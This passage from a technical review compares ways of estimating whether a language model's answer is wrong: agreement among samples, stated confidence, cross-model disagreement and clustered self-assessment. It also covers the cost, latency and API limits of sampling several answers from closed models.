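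He overstates the result when he calls the detectors "blind" to these claims, because entropy fell by only about a third. The test also leaves out true claims from the same positions in the text. If those become more predictable too, semantic entropy could still rank true claims above false ones.

### Disagreement without an error

Answers can also disagree without any of them being wrong, as with the question about the Philadelphia Eagles. A model asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War may sometimes say "Royalists" and sometimes "Parliamentarians", and both are correct. Conversely, a model may name the same club every time it is asked "Which club was first to win all three of those tournaments?", although nobody can answer that without knowing which tournaments are meant.

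In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) built 539 sets of three related questions to separate these cases. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one lacks a detail needed to answer it. The team tested three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

All the families of methods tracked correctness best on the questions with a single right answer, where uncertainty comes mainly from gaps in the model's knowledge. When several answers were acceptable, scores based on token probabilities could beat agreement, which scores varied answers lower even when all of them are acceptable. On the vague questions, the models nearly always guessed at an interpretation instead of asking for the missing detail. Stated confidence was the best method on these questions for Qwen 2.5 14B and the second best for Gemma 3 12B.

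When the researchers mixed all three kinds of question, however, agreement methods often performed best. This supports those methods, but the comparison used only the best method from each family, chosen after the results were known. The grading also counted any direct answer to a vague question as wrong, so a method could do well just by recognizing vague questions.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

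Perhaps models can learn to detect the errors they make consistently. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics didn't appear in training.

They compared each prediction with the model's true accuracy on the question and with its output consistency,

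$$\mathrm{Con}=1-\frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy over the $M$ options. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.03 each, its consistency is 0.71. Its accuracy is 0.91 if the favoured option is right and 0.03 if it is wrong.

Training raised the correlation between predicted and true accuracy from 0.04, when the untrained models stated a number, to 0.73. But what the models learned depended on the subject. On medical questions, the predictions of Qwen3.5-9B tracked its consistency (a correlation of 0.94) more closely than its accuracy (0.81). It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, even on the many questions where it almost always chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

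The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical and scientific ones came from new fields such as ophthalmology. When models were trained on arithmetic and tested on the other subjects, their predictions also followed consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled the training data, the more closely the predictions followed consistency instead of accuracy.

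Because the models had been rewarded only for predicting accuracy, this is good evidence that consistency is easier to learn than accuracy and is the one that generalizes. It also fits the results for external calibrators, which ranked answers less well when their training left out whole subject areas. But Yax and colleagues tested only small models that answered without reasoning, and a prediction made before the answer can't be based on anything in the answer.

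### Asking the question in other ways

A model that always fails on one wording of a question may answer correctly when the question is worded differently. *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (Feng, Htut and colleagues, 2024) uses this in a method called DiverseAgentEntropy. The model first answers several questions that depend on the same fact. For example, one question might be which city Zeus was the patron of, and another where his most important sanctuary stood. Each question starts a separate conversation with the same model, and each conversation is called an agent. In each round, an agent receives the question and answer of another agent that disagrees with it, then keeps or changes its own answer to the original question.

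The uncertainty score is the entropy of the agents' final answers, with more weight given to agents that changed their answers less often. An agent that changed its answer in $r$ of $R$ rounds gets a weight proportional to $R-r+1$. Suppose that after three rounds four agents have each switched once and settled on Olympia, while a fifth has answered Corinth throughout. The weights are 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, so Olympia gets 12/16 of the total weight, or 0.75, and the entropy is 0.56.

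Over five datasets combined, the method had an AUROC of 0.833 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 0.713 for Llama 3 70B, against 0.792 and 0.694 for semantic entropy. Paraphrasing alone did little for Claude, which was right on 81.5% of the questions it answered after voting over five paraphrases and on 82.3% after five repeats of the original wording. The useful parts of the method were the questions from different angles and the exchange between agents, which required far more computation than five samples.

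The method can't recover a fact the model doesn't have. Feng and colleagues prove that the agents converge on the truth if the model already has it. On 50 questions whose answers the model didn't have, the agents ended with the answer "I don't know" in 54% of cases, failed to agree in 36% and settled on the same wrong answer in 10%.

Newer models also make many errors that persist when the question is reworded. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently wrong on about 5% to 7% of test items, depending on how much agreement counts as consistent. In 77.7% of these cases, the model gave an identical wrong answer to all three variants of the question.

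For multiple-choice questions, an alternative that takes little compute is to shuffle the options, which exposes answers that depend on position. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same after shuffling in only 56% of cases, and GPT-4.1-mini's in 35%. Shuffling still misses many errors. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested twelve models on 1,700 questions with the options in eight orders, and between 12.1% and 27.0% of the questions got the same wrong answer every time.

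### Comparing different models

Another model may have learned the fact that the first one got wrong, or may at least be wrong in a different way. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a score that needs only text. Let $R'$ be the answers of the model under test, $R_i$ the answers of the $i$-th comparison model, and $\bar s$ the average similarity between two sets of answers. Then

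$$\mathrm{AU}=1-\bar s(R',R'),\qquad \mathrm{TU}=1-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bar s(R',R_i),\qquad \mathrm{EU}=\mathrm{TU}-\mathrm{AU}.$$

AU is the usual measure of disagreement among one model's answers, and EU measures the extra disagreement between models. TU, the score the paper recommends, is the sum of the two. The model's agreement with itself cancels out of that sum, so TU measures how far its answers differ from those of the comparison models. If a model always answers Corinth, its AU is 0, but its TU is 0.75 if three of four comparison models always answer Olympia and the fourth always answers Corinth.

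In the main experiment, the researchers compared two answers from each of five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with ten answers from one model. TU had a higher average AUROC on all ten tasks. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, and 0.13 on translation from German. It was small on TruthfulQA and school arithmetic. AUROC on SimpleQA rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. TU doesn't always make a better filter. When an application kept the 80% of answers with the best scores, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA but fell from 75.0% to 73.0% on TruthfulQA.

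Comparing a model's answers with those of other models gives false alarms when a task has many good answers, such as when two models write different but equally accurate summaries of one article. It also gives false alarms when the models have different strengths, because the others may be wrong where the model under test is right. Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models was most informative on datasets where they tended to get the same questions right. On TriviaQA, larger comparison models helped more. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a better model's knowledge, and a user who has a better model could use it directly.

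*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how low a probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer, so the second model doesn't have to generate its own. On MMLU, this measure predicted correctness better than the first model's own entropy in 12 of 15 pairs of models. It also works for a closed model.

Tan and colleagues instead trained a probe on the hidden states of a second model as that model read the answers. On science questions, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B separated the self-consistent errors of Qwen 2.5 7B from its right answers with an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.825 for a probe on Qwen's own hidden states. The method requires labelled answers, as an external calibrator does.

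### Errors that models share

All these comparisons fail when the second model makes the same error as the first. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. At that rate, a second model would expose about 11 of the 12 consistent errors in the 100-question case. If the two models shared half of those errors, the second would expose six.

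Other tests found more overlap. In *FinExam-10K* (2026), a set of finance exam questions, all 17 models failed on 188 questions, and on 41 of those they all chose the same wrong option. Some of these failures may be due to the questions themselves, since three quarters of the 188 lacked part of their context.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) covers models that grade texts. On the texts where the decision model Jev made its most confident errors, language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected from their general tendencies. But human raters had disagreed about most of these texts, so some of the "errors" may be matters of opinion.

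*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives a clearer example of how models come to share an error. A panel of four models from different families was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 GPQA questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. Two of the six were grading mistakes. In one of the four real errors, all the models gave an energy per mole, as chemists usually do, when the expected answer was per gram, so adding a fifth model that followed the same convention would not have helped.

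### How common consistent errors are

Whether agreement is good enough for a given use depends largely on the share of questions that a model gets wrong every time. Published figures for this share vary widely. In a small test with 100 trivia questions, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*) found that all three extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight.

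| Source | Models | Questions | What the error survived | Consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | Two model families | Trivia | Three more samples | 4% and 2% |
| *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Various formats | Three variants of the question | About 5% to 7% |
| Arana and colleagues | Four models from 2024 and 2025 | Arithmetic, multiple choice, formatting | Five samples | 8% |
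| *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* | Twelve models | Questions with listed options | Eight orders of the options | 12% to 27% |
| *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* | GPT-4.1 | GPQA | Runs by different experimenters | 28% |

These figures can't show how the share depends on subject, because the models and definitions of consistency differ as well as the questions. To find out, researchers would have to test several current models on several subjects, using the same number of samples, temperature and rewordings.

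They would also have to check the answer keys, because a wrong key can make a right answer look like a consistent error. If about 3% of the questions are faulty, as OpenAI estimates for SimpleQA, a measured share of 5% could come mostly from real errors or mostly from faulty questions. Estimating a share of about 5% to within two percentage points would also take roughly 450 questions per subject.

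A developer can run the same test on questions from their own application. If the share is 1% and users can tolerate an error rate of 2%, withholding answers that vary may be enough. If it is 12%, as in the invented case, drawing more samples from the same model will not bring the error rate down to 2%.

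## Can one answer tell as much as several?

When a model's errors vary from one answer to the next, extra answers may expose them, but the user has to pay for each one. Some results suggest that one answer is enough. G-NLL, which needs only the greedy answer, narrowly outperformed agreement among ten answers, and Pinocchio, which reads a single answer, outperformed every sampling method that Hayes and colleagues tried. But both comparisons used the extra answers only to measure agreement. A user can also collect the confidence stated in each answer, which makes a second answer much more useful.

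### Up to eight answers from reasoning models

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how much each extra answer adds. They tested three open models that reason at length before answering: gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Most of the 17 tasks were multiple choice. Three were in mathematics, eight in science, engineering and economics (STEM), and six in a humanities group that also includes law, psychology and business.

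Each model answered every question ten times and stated its confidence each time. To imitate a user who draws $K$ answers, the researchers picked $K$ of the ten at random, computed the scores, and repeated this many times. If $a_i$ is the $i$-th answer, $c_i$ its stated confidence and $\hat a$ the most common answer, with ties broken at random, the scores are

$$\mathrm{SC}=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat a],\qquad \mathrm{VC}=\frac{1}{|\{i:a_i=\hat a\}|}\sum_{i:\,a_i=\hat a}c_i,$$

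$$\mathrm{SCVC}=\lambda\,\mathrm{SC}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{VC}.$$

SC is self-consistency, and VC is the average stated confidence of the answers that match the most common one. SCVC combines the two, with $\lambda=0.5$ in the main experiment.

Suppose a model answers "Corinth" twice, with confidences of 90% and 80%. SC is 1, VC is 0.85 and the combined score is 0.925. If the second answer were "Olympia" and the tie went to "Corinth", SC would fall to 0.5, but VC would rise to 0.90 even though the two answers disagree. The combined score would be 0.70.

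The table gives the average AUROC over the three models and the tasks in each group.

| Score | Answers | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated confidence** | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| **Stated confidence** | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| **Self-consistency** | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| **Self-consistency** | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| **Combined** | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
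| **Combined** | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Confidence stated in one answer ranked answers better than agreement between two, and on the STEM tasks it matched agreement among five (0.732). But a score combining confidence and agreement from two answers beat either measure alone from eight. This held for the averages in all three groups and for 14 of the 17 individual tasks.

Law was one of the exceptions. Stated confidence barely beat guessing there, with an AUROC of 0.574 from one answer and 0.594 from eight, while self-consistency reached 0.668 with eight. Averaging can remove noise from the stated numbers, but it can't help much if they contain little information.

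The mathematics results are probably weaker than they look. One of the three tasks is AIME, a school mathematics competition. The test had only 60 problems, and gpt-oss-20b got between one and three of them wrong. An AUROC based on so few errors is very unreliable, yet AIME counts for a third of the average. Without AIME, the gain from using the combined score from two answers instead of the stated confidence from one drops from 0.129 to 0.079, not far above the 0.064 in the other two groups. The combined score from two answers is then 0.816, almost the same as the 0.812 for stated confidence from eight.

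The prompt also made the single-answer score perform worse in mathematics. In a separate comparison, replacing the main experiment's prompt with a plainer request for a number raised the AUROC from 0.694 to 0.732. Having the model reread and judge its full reasoning reached 0.738 at best, a gain that hardly justifies a second pass.

Extra samples can also improve the answer itself, which AUROC doesn't measure. With eight answers, a majority vote raised accuracy from 89.6% to 91.9% in mathematics and from 79.1% to 81.0% in STEM. With two answers, accuracy didn't change, because when the two differ, the vote is tied and the choice between them is random.

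### What a long reasoning trace already contains

There is a good argument that reasoning models should gain little from repeated sampling. When a model answers directly, its alternative answers appear only in other samples. A reasoning model may compare several answers, such as Corinth and Olympia, before choosing one within a single sample. Its stated confidence can then reflect how close the choice was. Long reasoning may also correct many of the errors that vary between samples, so that a larger share of the remaining errors are the same across samples.

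Del and colleagues tested this by running gpt-oss-20b at high and low reasoning effort on mathematics, physics and psychology questions and comparing the results at equal token budgets. Self-consistency was markedly weaker at high effort, while stated confidence remained strong. This supports the part of the argument about agreement, but only for one model.

But the combined score improved a lot with the second answer, so even a long trace must miss something that extra samples can show. This may be because a model can commit to a wrong approach early in its reasoning and never reach the alternative, whereas a second run may start differently.

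The two signals' rankings of the questions differed most when there were few samples, and differed more in mathematics than in other areas. Combining the signals helped most in these cases. With more samples, the rankings became more similar, so combining the signals helped less.

The weight $\lambda$ hardly mattered, as long as neither signal's weight was zero. With two samples, SC can only be 0.5 or 1, so at equal weights a disagreement lowers the combined score by 0.25, while a drop in stated confidence from 100% to 85% lowers it by only 0.075. When stated confidences are all high, the combined score therefore mostly ranks questions with matching answers above the rest, with stated confidence setting the order within each group.

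### Twenty-four methods with five samples

Wang and Zhang compared a much wider range of methods, all of which need only text. They tested 24 of them on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, with 500 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA had open answers, which GPT-5.1 graded, and TruthfulQA was multiple choice. Methods based on sampling drew five answers at a temperature of 1.

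For stated confidence, the researchers tried four ways of asking, each with one answer and with five. With five answers, they grouped those with the same meaning, averaged the confidence in each group and chose the group with the highest average. They note that inconsistent samples can lower the score, so it also reflects how well the answers agree. The table shows the average AUROC over the four models and the three open-answer datasets.

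| Score | One answer | Five answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated confidence: one number** | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| **Stated confidence: two candidates** | 0.746 | 0.820 |
| **Stated confidence: full distribution** | 0.771 | 0.825 |
| **Hedging words** | 0.698 | 0.790 |
| **Semantic entropy** | – | 0.761 |
| **SelfCheckGPT** | – | 0.783 |

Having a model spread its confidence over several candidates in a single answer did slightly better than semantic entropy with five samples, and only about 0.01 worse than SelfCheckGPT, the best of the eleven agreement methods. Five answers with stated confidence did better than either. As in the other study, extra answers helped most when the method also used the model's own assessment.

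The results for GPT-5-mini differed from those for the other models:

| Model | Full distribution, one answer | SelfCheckGPT, five answers | Full distribution, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | 0.765 | 0.801 | 0.826 |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 0.750 | 0.789 | 0.829 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 0.754 | 0.791 | 0.837 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0.817 | 0.750 | 0.809 |

For GPT-5-mini, a single answer was clearly better than agreement and about as good as five answers with stated confidence. This fits the idea that long reasoning makes agreement less informative, but Wang and Zhang suggest another explanation, that GPT-5-mini may vary its wording more, which makes methods that compare texts less accurate. The low figure in the last column is also due to CoQA, where the model made only about 28 errors in 500 questions. On the other two datasets, four more answers raised its AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03.

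Sampling usually improved calibration too, because it lowered confidence that was too high. When Qwen3-4B stated its confidence as a single number on HotpotQA, sampling five answers instead of one lowered its ECE from 0.643 to 0.319. But GPT-5-mini was already well calibrated on CoQA, where it was right about 95% of the time. Sampling raised its ECE there from 0.010 to 0.108, because a few stray samples made the model look less reliable than it was.

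Some of the 24 methods combine signals by design, with uneven results. SteerConf asks the question under several prompts that push the model towards more or less caution, then multiplies the average stated confidence by two factors that measure how steady the confidence was and how often the answers agreed. Its AUROC of 0.826 was the highest in the study, but its calibration could be poor. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini reacted so strongly to the most cautious prompt that SteerConf's ECE was 0.44.

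DiNCo reached 0.817. It lowers the model's stated confidence in an answer if the model is also confident in rival answers, then averages the result with self-consistency. For example, if a model gives 90% to each of two rival answers, Corinth and Olympia, when asked about each, neither figure is very reliable.

BSDetector combines the agreement between sampled answers with the model's verdict on its own answer. It scored 0.776, slightly below SelfCheckGPT, so combining signals doesn't automatically help. The verdict can only be "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure", which gives the method few ways to distinguish answers with the same level of agreement.

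More computation didn't guarantee a better score either. Collab, which has five agents propose answers and five more discuss them, scored 0.787, almost the same as SelfCheckGPT. Wang and Zhang suspect that the discussion sometimes led most of the agents to a wrong answer.

On the multiple-choice questions, methods that explicitly used the listed options had a clearer advantage. T3, for example, asks the model to argue for each option in turn before it gives probabilities. When the question lists every possible answer, a user doesn't need extra samples to find the alternatives.

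### Turning the samples into a multiple-choice question

A few sampled answers can supply the options for turning an open question into a multiple-choice one. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) uses a helper model to group the greedy answer and a few sampled ones by meaning. It then gives the model that produced the answers a multiple-choice question with one option for each group, plus "None of the above". For Zeus, the options might be (A) Olympia, (B) Corinth, (C) Athens and (D) None of the above. The greedy answer is always option A, so the confidence in it is the probability of the token "A" out of the whole vocabulary, not just the option letters.

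The method therefore needs access to the model's probabilities, which Cao and colleagues name as its main limitation for closed models. A user without that access could ask the model to state its probabilities in words, but the researchers didn't test that.

They used seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The questions were 9,960 from TriviaQA and 3,610 from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Averaged over the seven models, the AUROCs were as follows:

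| Method | Extra answers | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability of the greedy answer** | 0 | 0.884 | 0.756 |
| **P(True), without sampled answers** | 0 | 0.840 | 0.728 |
| **Semantic entropy** | 2 | 0.784 | 0.730 |
| **Semantic entropy** | 8 | 0.835 | 0.775 |
| **Clustered self-assessment** | 2 | 0.924 | 0.837 |
| **Clustered self-assessment** | 8 | 0.932 | 0.841 |

With two extra answers, clustered self-assessment did far better than semantic entropy with eight. Going from two to eight added less than 0.01.

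Two samples give only a rough idea of how often a model gives each answer, but they can be enough to include a competing answer. The model can then evaluate that competitor directly, which it can't do in P(True) because it is shown only one answer. When the researchers listed every sample as a separate option instead of grouping those with the same meaning, the AUROC with eight samples fell to 0.895 on TriviaQA and 0.761 on Natural Questions. If three options all mean Olympia, the model has to divide its probability among them.

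Reversing the order of the options made little difference to the Qwen models but lowered the AUROC of the two Gemma models by about 0.02 on Natural Questions. A more serious limitation is that the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models had been trained only to predict the next word. The versions people normally use have been trained further, which can distort token probabilities, so the method may work less well on them.

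The researchers also trained a probe to predict the clustered score from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B, so that later questions would need only one answer. On Natural Questions, which wasn't in the training data, this probe had a better Brier score than probes trained on semantic entropy or on correctness. Like semantic entropy probes, it needs access to the hidden states.

### Why studies reach different conclusions

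Whether one answer works better than several can depend on the questions alone. Cao and colleagues found that on TriviaQA, the probability of the greedy answer did better than semantic entropy with eight extra samples for all seven models. On Natural Questions, semantic entropy did better for all five Qwen models but worse for both Gemma models. The sampling method and the grader were the same throughout.

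The comparison between one answer and several also depends on the answer format and the grading method. Probability scores suit short phrases, while agreement between samples is easy to count when the answers are multiple-choice letters. Grading by word overlap can favour probability scores.

A weak baseline can make the difference between methods look larger than it is. In Wang and Zhang's results, SelfCheckGPT beats a single answer by about 0.06 if the model states one number, but by only about 0.01 if it states a full distribution. Sampling methods can be weak baselines too. The comparison with G-NLL left out agreement scores for the particular answer being tested. SelfCheckGPT gives such a score, which may be why it beat semantic entropy in Wang and Zhang's results.

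Counting answers is a poor way to compare how much computation methods use, since one answer after long reasoning may take more tokens than several short ones. It also leaves out the labelled data a method needs. Pinocchio learned from graded answers, while the agreement scores it beat used none. A researcher could give the same labels to a sampling method, for example by training a small model to predict correctness from agreement, stated confidence and the type of question.

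Extra samples may also change which answer the researchers grade. Del and colleagues grade the majority answer, so the scores from one sample and from eight are partly for different answers. Wang and Zhang use the same low-temperature answer for all agreement methods, but the method that uses stated confidence from five samples chooses its own answer. Average accuracy differed by no more than about one percentage point in their experiments, so the effect there is probably small.

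A fair test would start with one fixed answer to each question and grade it once. Every method would score that answer with the same access to the model, the same labelled examples and the same number of tokens, counting all reasoning and any calls to helper models. Each method would use the best prompt its developers could find by testing on a separate set of questions. If drawing several samples also improved the answer, the researchers would report that separately.

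The test would also need enough wrong answers, and margins of error that account for the choice of questions. Del and colleagues' margins reflect only which of the ten samples they drew. When they draw eight of the ten, any two draws share at least six samples, so the margins shrink even if there are too few questions.

### Findings with support from several studies

None of the studies meets all these conditions, but some results recur despite the differences in method. A good scoring method applied to one answer does about as well as several answers used only to measure agreement. This was true of the greedy answer's probability on TriviaQA in two studies, and of stated confidence in the other two. Natural Questions and the law questions were exceptions.

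Several answers measure reliability better than one when the method also uses the model's own judgement of them. Del and colleagues found this with an average of two scores, Wang and Zhang with stated confidence from five samples, and Cao and colleagues with a multiple-choice question. Most of the benefit comes from the first one or two extra answers. Going from two answers to eight added 0.02 to 0.04 to the combined score of Del and colleagues, while self-consistency alone, which measures agreement among the answers, gained 0.08 to 0.09. A user who can generate only one extra answer should not rely on agreement alone.

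Other findings rest on a single study or a single model. Only the experiment with gpt-oss-20b shows directly that long reasoning weakens agreement. The larger benefit of combining signals in mathematics comes from one study and depends heavily on 60 competition problems. Del and colleagues suggest that the benefit is larger there because developers train reasoning models mostly on mathematics, but they didn't test this. The large lead of clustered self-assessment was reported by its own developers, who tested it on models that didn't reason before answering. None of the three studies tested a model released in 2026, so it is unknown how much a second answer adds for the newest systems.

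## Why a closed model may have to be judged from one answer

Researchers can draw as many extra answers as their budget allows, but a company that runs a closed model for its customers often can't. The practical argument for scoring a single answer is that the provider hides the model's probabilities, and that extra answers cost too much, take too long, and sometimes can't be obtained at all.

Cui and colleagues object that methods that draw several answers can't score one given response, are inefficient, and miss errors a model makes every time. The first objection is too strong, because SelfCheckGPT scores a given response by comparing it with other sampled answers. The third applies equally to methods that use the probability of a single answer. Only the objection about efficiency remains, and its strength depends on the provider's prices and how long users will wait.

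### What the provider returns

OpenAI's reasoning models have a reasoning effort setting, which on some models goes down to "none". According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as of 25 November 2026, developers have to remove any request for token probabilities or a particular temperature unless the effort is "none". Several models don't offer "none". According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, as of 22 November, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject it.

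| Model | Release in 2026 | Can the user turn reasoning off? | Token probabilities and choice of temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 3 September | No | No |
| **GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna** | 22 September | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 29 September | No | No |
| **GPT-6.1 Terra** | 26 October | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol** | 17 November | No | No, if the rule for GPT-6 still applies |

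Turning reasoning off to get the probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because the model then gives a different, often worse answer. The probabilities describe that answer, not the one the model would have reached by reasoning.

None of these models returns its raw reasoning. A developer can request a summary, but it may leave out the alternatives that the model considered and rejected. Methods such as multicalibration with reasoning groups look for these alternatives.

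Access to token probabilities can also change between model versions. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported still receiving some token probabilities from GPT-5.1, while other models in the GPT-5 series returned an error. An application that relies on these probabilities may stop working when its developer moves to a newer model.

The table covers one provider. Hayes and colleagues write that Claude and Gemini also expose little of their internal signal, and that recent models increasingly hide even token probabilities. This is a general remark, not a survey of interfaces, so customers of other providers need to check the documentation for their version.

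These restrictions don't favour one answer over several. They rule out G-NLL but still allow methods that sample several answers and count how many match, although the user can't raise the temperature to make the answers vary more. The remaining single-answer alternatives to repeated sampling are stated confidence and an external judge.

A user who needs token probabilities can also choose an open model. OpenAI publishes some, and developers who run them can read the full reasoning, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. A less accurate open model could be the better choice if its errors are easier to find. Suppose a closed model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, an open one gets 15 wrong, and an application withholds the 20 most doubtful answers from each. If these include 4 of the closed model's errors and 10 of the open model's, the application shows 6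 errors with the closed model and 5 with the open one. Whether real models behave like this depends on the questions, and token probabilities are hard to interpret after long reasoning even when the user can see them.

### What ten answers cost

Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the user sends, and output tokens, which the model generates. OpenAI counts hidden reasoning as output, so customers pay for text they can't read. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol cost $20 per million output tokens from 21 August 2026, a promotional price that the company guaranteed until 21 November. At that price, an answer of 5,000 tokens including reasoning costs $0.10, and ten such answers cost $1.00.

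Prices differ widely between models. A million output tokens cost $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as of September (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). The table assumes 5,000 output tokens per answer and excludes input costs.

| Model | Output price per million tokens | A million questions, one answer each | A million questions, ten answers each |
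|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Luna** | $0.50 | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| **GPT-6.2 Sol** | $10 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol (promotional price)** | $20 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | $40 | $200,000 | $2 million |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | $50 | $250,000 | $2.5 million |

The cost of sampling answers depends as much on the length of the reasoning as on the price per token. OpenAI says its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. At $20 per million tokens, ten answers of 500 tokens each cost $0.10 in total, while ten of 30,000 tokens each cost $6.00.

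Scoring a single answer costs little by comparison. If a stated confidence takes 20 extra tokens, it adds $0.0004 to a $0.10 answer, or $400 for a million questions. Giving a probability for each of several candidate answers might take 60 tokens, or $1,200 for a million questions. These estimates hold only if the request doesn't make the model reason for longer. An external judge that takes a tenth of a second per answer, as Pinocchio does, would need about 28 hours for a million answers. If a suitable processor rents for $3 an hour, that would cost about $83, though the developer also has to pay for labelled answers.

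Most of the benefit, however, comes from the first one or two extra answers, so ten answers aren't the fairest comparison. With one extra answer per question, the bill for GPT-5.6 Sol is $200,000 instead of $1 million.

Whether an extra answer is worth $0.10 depends on what an error costs. If one extra answer per question lets an application catch one more error per 100 questions, catching that error costs $10. If nine extra answers per question catch two more errors per 100, catching each one costs $45. A wrong tax deadline could easily cost someone more than either amount, while a wrong answer in a trivia game costs almost nothing.

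Caching makes repeated questions cheaper, but only for input. When several requests begin with the same text, the provider can store its processed form and charge less for reusing it. Cached input for GPT-6.2 Astra costs $0.40 per million tokens, compared with $8 for ordinary input, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Storing the text can cost extra. For GPT-5.6, it costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*.

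Suppose a user asks GPT-6.2 Astra about a 20,000-token contract, and each answer takes 5,000 tokens. One answer costs $0.36, with $0.16 for input and $0.20 for output. Ten answers cost $3.60 without caching. With caching, assuming the same 1.25 rate for storage, they cost $2.27, of which $2.00 is for output. For a question of one or two sentences, caching saves almost nothing.

### Waiting for the slowest answer

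If a model generates 100 tokens a second, an answer of 5,000 tokens takes 50 seconds, and ten answers generated one after another take more than eight minutes. Having the model state its confidence in one answer adds a fraction of a second, as does scoring the answer with a small judge model.

An application can request all ten answers at once, which removes most of the delay, but a score that uses all ten can't be computed until the slowest arrives. If each answer has a 10% chance of taking more than two minutes, and the delays are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten will take that long. The application could set a time limit and use whatever has arrived, but the missing answers would tend to be those with the longest reasoning, which may also be the most likely to differ from the rest.

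Sending many requests at once can also make some of them fail, because OpenAI's API can reject requests when traffic rises too quickly. Caching may also help less, because simultaneous requests can arrive before the provider has stored the text they share.

OpenAI offers a Fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol that is up to 2.5 times as fast as standard processing, at twice the price. It would cut the 50 seconds to 20 at best, and raise the cost of ten answers from $1.00 to $2.00.

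Often the user doesn't need the score immediately. A delay of several minutes makes no difference when a company processes a batch of documents overnight. If someone is reading a long report, a chatbot can show its first answer and add a warning a minute later if the other answers disagree. But a warning that late doesn't work for a spoken reply, or for software that acts on the answer as soon as it arrives.

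### When nobody can ask again

Suppose an auditor wants to know which of last year's chatbot answers about benefits were wrong. The stored transcripts contain the questions and answers, but may not include the developer's instructions or the documents the chatbot looked up. Asking the model again would show how it answers today, with different information. The auditor also can't recover a confidence the model never stated. An external judge can still score the transcripts, and the auditor can calibrate the judge's scores by having people grade about 100 of them, without access to the original model.

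The model may also have changed, even if its name hasn't. OpenAI's model name chat-latest always points to the latest model in ChatGPT, and in 2026 the company replaced the model behind it on dates including 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. If a user saved an answer on 6 October and sampled four more on 8 October, the answers would come from two different models. They might then disagree just because the newer model had learned something new.

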